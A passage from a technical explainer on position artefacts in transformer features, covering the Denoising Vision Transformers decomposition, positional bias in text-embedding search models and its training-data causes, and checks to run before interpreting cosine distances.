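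Neither position nor frequency alone fully explains the outliers. Newer support for a link with frequency comes from *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026), which cites evidence that outliers in the last layer raise the scores of common tokens by a constant amount.

### Separating position from image content

Images allow a more direct test of whether removing position helps. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and adds a position embedding. Plots of its output vectors, or features, often contain a grid-like pattern that is similar for very different images, even though the features should depend on what each patch shows.

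Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, trace this pattern to the position embeddings. The model still produced the pattern when they replaced the image with zeros, leaving only the position embeddings. In video, the pattern stayed in the same place while the scene changed. A model trained without position embeddings did not show the pattern. The test with zeros needs no retraining, so it avoids the main weakness of the RoBERTa comparison.

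The researchers write each output as

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(position) + h(x, position)

where f is the image content, g is a position artefact that does not depend on the image, and h is the interaction between them. This resembles Song and Zhong's split, but f describes the content of each patch, while a context mean describes a whole text.

Cropping makes it possible to estimate f and g separately, because the same object can appear at different positions. Suppose one entry of the feature vector is 5 for a cat's eye in the top-left patch and 9 when a different crop moves the eye to the centre. For the cat's ear, the same entry is 2 in the top-left patch and 6 in the centre. Moving to the centre adds 4 in both cases, so content and position add. If the ear's value in the centre were 8 instead, content and position would interact. Song and Zhong's texts offered no such repeated measurements.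 Crops are an imperfect comparison, since they also change what surrounds the object.

Yang and colleagues resize, crop and flip each image many times and fit f and g together. They then hold g fixed and fit the interaction, with a penalty that keeps it small. Because this is slow, they train a single extra transformer layer on 10,000 cleaned examples to clean the features of new images in one step.

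The cleaned features' statistical dependence on position, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.44 to 0.22 in the model DINOv2 and from 0.34 to 0.06 in DeiT-III. Some of the remaining dependence may come from the content of the images, because sky tends to appear at the top of photographs and ground at the bottom.

The next table compares performance before and after cleaning. In the segmentation tests, a simple classifier labels every pixel, and the score measures how much the predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. The depth score is the percentage of pixels whose estimated distance is accurate.

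| Image model | Segmentation, VOC2012 | Segmentation, ADE20k | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 63.00 → 66.22 | 31.03 → 32.40 | 73.19 → 73.53 |
| DeiT-III | 70.62 → 73.36 | 32.73 → 36.57 | 72.16 → 71.36 |
| EVA-02 | 71.52 → 73.15 | 37.45 → 37.87 | 63.68 → 68.52 |
| CLIP | 77.78 → 79.01 | 40.51 → 41.10 | 73.95 → 74.61 |
| DINOv2 | 83.60 → 84.84 | 47.29 → 48.66 | 86.88 → 87.58 |

Cleaning improved every segmentation score and all but one of the depth scores, although DINO did slightly worse on a second measure of depth. Object detection improved in every model tested, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The largest gain was in finding objects without labels, where DINOv2's score on one dataset rose from 30.8 to 58.0. That test uses the length of the feature vectors to locate objects, so it is particularly sensitive to artefacts that change this length.

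One experiment directly tests whether close vectors show similar things by labelling each pixel according to its 20 nearest neighbours among the features of other images. The original DINOv2 features scored 65.35. Combining many crops without modelling position raised the score to 67.81, including the additive position term raised it to 70.82, and including the interaction raised it to 70.94. Modelling position therefore accounted for just over half the total gain, and nearly all of that share came from the additive term.

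### Search models and the start of a document

Search systems often use a text-embedding model to turn each document into a single vector, then return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The vector may be the average of the document's hidden states or the hidden state of one special token. Position here means where a piece of information appears in the document.

Subtracting a fixed position vector would not correct this kind of bias, which can arise even when the section vectors contain no position information. Suppose a document has two sections with perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the model weights them 0.8 and 0.2. The document's vector then has a cosine of 0.97 with the first section's vector and 0.24 with the second's.

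Most recent embedding models give more weight to the start of a text. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents or removed parts of them. Changes at the start lowered cosine similarity to the original vector by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end, regardless of how the model encoded position.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined Wikipedia articles in different orders, so that each article appeared in every position. They then used the mGTE model to compare the vector of the joined document with the vector of each article on its own. With three German articles, the average cosine was 0.94 for the first article and 0.43 for the other two. In English, the values were much closer together, at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.64.

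The bias tends to grow with document length. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, tested ten models in ten languages. Their sensitivity index is one minus the ratio of a model's worst score to its best across places in a document. A model that scores 0.8 for information in the best place and 0.6 in the worst has an index of 0.25. The average index was 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.41 for those of about 1,500 to 2,000. NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end instead, and two other models had an index of only about 0.2 even on the longest documents.

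Training data seems to be a major cause. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, found that the bias appeared when a model learned to match related texts and grew when they trained it further on a common set of search queries. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested this directly by training eight language models for search on documents whose relevant passage was always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly over all three. Every model, including a TinyLlama model without position encoding, came to favour the part of the document where the answers had been in its training data.

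Changing either the attention weights or the training data can reduce the bias. Schuhmacher and colleagues made mGTE's special token spread its attention evenly over blocks of the document, which greatly reduced the first article's advantage without retraining. They did not thoroughly test whether this improves search. Yu and colleagues tested search with models trained on the balanced data. On one benchmark, this training reduced the sensitivity index by 57–87% compared with each model's most biased version. The balanced version had the best average search quality of the four versions for five of the eight models and was close to the best for the other three.

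On three standard benchmarks, the balanced models did not always win. The table gives search scores averaged over the eight models, where 1 would be perfect:

| Place of answers in training | SciFact | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.351 | 0.338 | 0.491 |
| Middle | 0.368 | 0.192 | 0.164 |
| End | 0.340 | 0.165 | 0.156 |
| Balanced | 0.393 | 0.284 | 0.357 |

In HotpotQA and FEVER, most of the relevant information is near the beginning of the documents, so a bias towards the opening helps. In SciFact it is more spread out, and the balanced models did best. A high benchmark score can therefore partly reflect where the answers are in the documents.

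### What to check before interpreting distances

It is useful to first measure the average cosine between unrelated texts in the same layer. If it is 0.5, a cosine of 0.6 is weak evidence of similar meaning. Multiplying each pair of vectors entry by entry, then dividing each product by the product of the vectors' lengths, shows how much each entry contributes to the cosine. If a few entries account for most of the average, subtracting the average vector and rescaling the entries should reduce their influence. Conclusions about which texts are similar should still hold after this correction. Luo and colleagues recommend systematic methods of this kind over clipping by hand.

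Subtracting the overall average does not remove the differences between positions, so position needs a separate check. In BERT, a researcher can shift the position numbers without changing the text. That shift has no effect in a rotary model, so the researcher has to put different introductions before the passage. If just moving a sentence lowers the cosine with its original vector to 0.9, the difference between cosines of 0.92 and 0.95 is too small to attribute to meaning. To check a document's vector, the researcher can reorder sections that do not depend on one another.

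Any correction should then bring distances closer to human judgements on examples that were not used to choose the layer, threshold or entries to remove. For search, the relevant passages in those examples should be spread throughout the documents, because a biased model can look better than a corrected one when the answers come early.
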